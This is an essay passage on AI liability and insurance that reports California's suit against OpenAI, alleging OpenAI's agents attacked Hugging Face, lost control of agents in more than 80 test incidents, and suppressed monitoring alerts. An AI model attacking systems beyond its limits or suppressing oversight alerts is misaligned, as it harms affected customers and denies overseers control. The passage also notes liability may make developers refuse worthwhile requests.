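The largest AI companies could pay for many disasters. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion, far more than this accident would cost. But if a catastrophe did $1 trillion of damage, a $50 million safeguard would break even for society by cutting the yearly probability by 0.005 percentage points. For a company that could pay only $131 billion, the same safeguard would have to cut the probability by 0.038 points, more than seven times as much. Shareholders could also lose the value of the business itself, which gives them more at stake than the cash. But Anthropic has signed about $895 billion in purchase commitments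 and leases, and some of those suppliers might compete with victims for whatever was left. Liability also could not make a company pay for a catastrophe that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to sue.

For smaller disasters, tracing the harm is probably the harder problem, since attackers may use several models and victims may not know that AI was involved. Liability is more effective when victims can tell that they were harmed. In a copyright case against Anthropic, for example, authors knew which books they had written, and a court could decide whether the company had copied them. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, and Semafor reported that some of the money would come from the company's own funds.

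Strict liability can also make a company too cautious. If a model helps a laboratory find a treatment, most of the benefit goes to patients, and the developer earns only what the laboratory pays for the answers. If the developer had to pay for all the harm its model caused but received only a tenth of the benefit, it would refuse many requests that were worth answering. Drug regulators face much the same incentive.

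### California sues OpenAI

Courts normally become involved after a serious loss, but California sued OpenAI over something closer to a near miss. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit on November 16, 2026, over the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face in July. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They gained access to five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on other models or datasets that its customers use.

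California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI ignored warning signs, failed to monitor its experiments properly and misled the public about its safety practices. The state called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state appeared to be singling out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Pusateri also pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

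The investigation may already have revealed more than voluntary disclosure did. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has tested this claim, and the two counts may define an incident differently. If the counts are comparable, the public knew about at most a third of the incidents, and anyone who used the public count to estimate the risk would have underestimated it.

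California's main claims against OpenAI are unfair competition, which covers deceptive business practices, and public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The state is asking a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group.

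The size of the penalty depends mostly on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents once per defendant, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted a million misled users the same way, the penalty would be $5 billion. Neither sum would measure the expected harm from another attack. The orders to change practices and surrender profits could affect OpenAI's decisions more, because they would directly reduce what it gained by saving on safeguards.

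The suit could also discourage candor. Part of the state's case rests on OpenAI's safety promises, so a company that had promised less might have been harder to sue for deception. Bonta also cites OpenAI's own reports that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other companies' lawyers may conclude that not publishing such findings is safer. A law that required every developer to report the same kinds of incident would reduce this problem by penalizing developers that stayed silent.

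### Insurance against AI losses

Insurance can turn the risk of a rare disaster into a regular bill. Suppose a company faces a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion claim. The expected loss is $100 million a year, and an insurer that adds 30% for its expenses and profit would charge $130 million. If a $50 million safeguard halved the risk and the insurer recognized this, the premium would fall by $65 million. The finance department would see the saving at the next renewal, whether or not the safeguard prevented an accident that year.

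An insurer can also pay for precautions that no single customer would pay for. The Institute for Law & AI compares this with fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects its neighbors, but its owner has little reason to count that benefit. A company that insures most of the street has more reason to support the precaution, because it pays fewer claims when fires don't spread. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers might fund safety research that helped all of them. However, a company that no longer bears its own losses may become less careful, so the insurer has to check the company's safeguards and adjust the premium accordingly.

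This works only if the insurer covers a large part of the loss. If the policy in the example paid at most $1 billion, the premium would be about $13 million, and halving the risk would save only $6.5 million, much less than the safeguard costs. Anthropic warns that insurers as a group may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. For the worst disasters, there may therefore be no premium from which managers could judge a safeguard's value, which would weaken their incentive to pay for it. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic also doubts whether insurers have the necessary expertise.

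Many insurers have moved away from AI risks instead of pricing them. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites an April 2026 report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. It argues that insurers are regulating "by withdrawal", since many businesses can't take on an activity without insurance for it. The approvals don't show how many policies contain an exclusion. When the insurer AIG sought permission to use such exclusions, it said it had "no plans to implement them at this time", according to Futurism's *Mind Your P's and C's*.

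If an insurance policy excludes losses from AI mistakes, a hospital that has to bear those losses itself may demand a safer model or decide not to use one, and the developer would see the lost sale. But the hospital would learn little from the exclusion about which model is safer, because the insurer treats models with strong and weak safeguards the same. A premium that varied with the quality of the safeguards would give both the hospital and the developer much better information.

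Semafor compares insuring AI with insuring against hacking, which insurers struggled to price in the 2010s because they had little experience of the losses. They lost a lot of money, then raised premiums, narrowed what they covered and built better models of the risk. As claims arrive, insurers could learn to price ordinary AI accidents in the same way. They would have no claims to learn from for a catastrophe that has never happened, and the first such catastrophe might cost more than they could pay.
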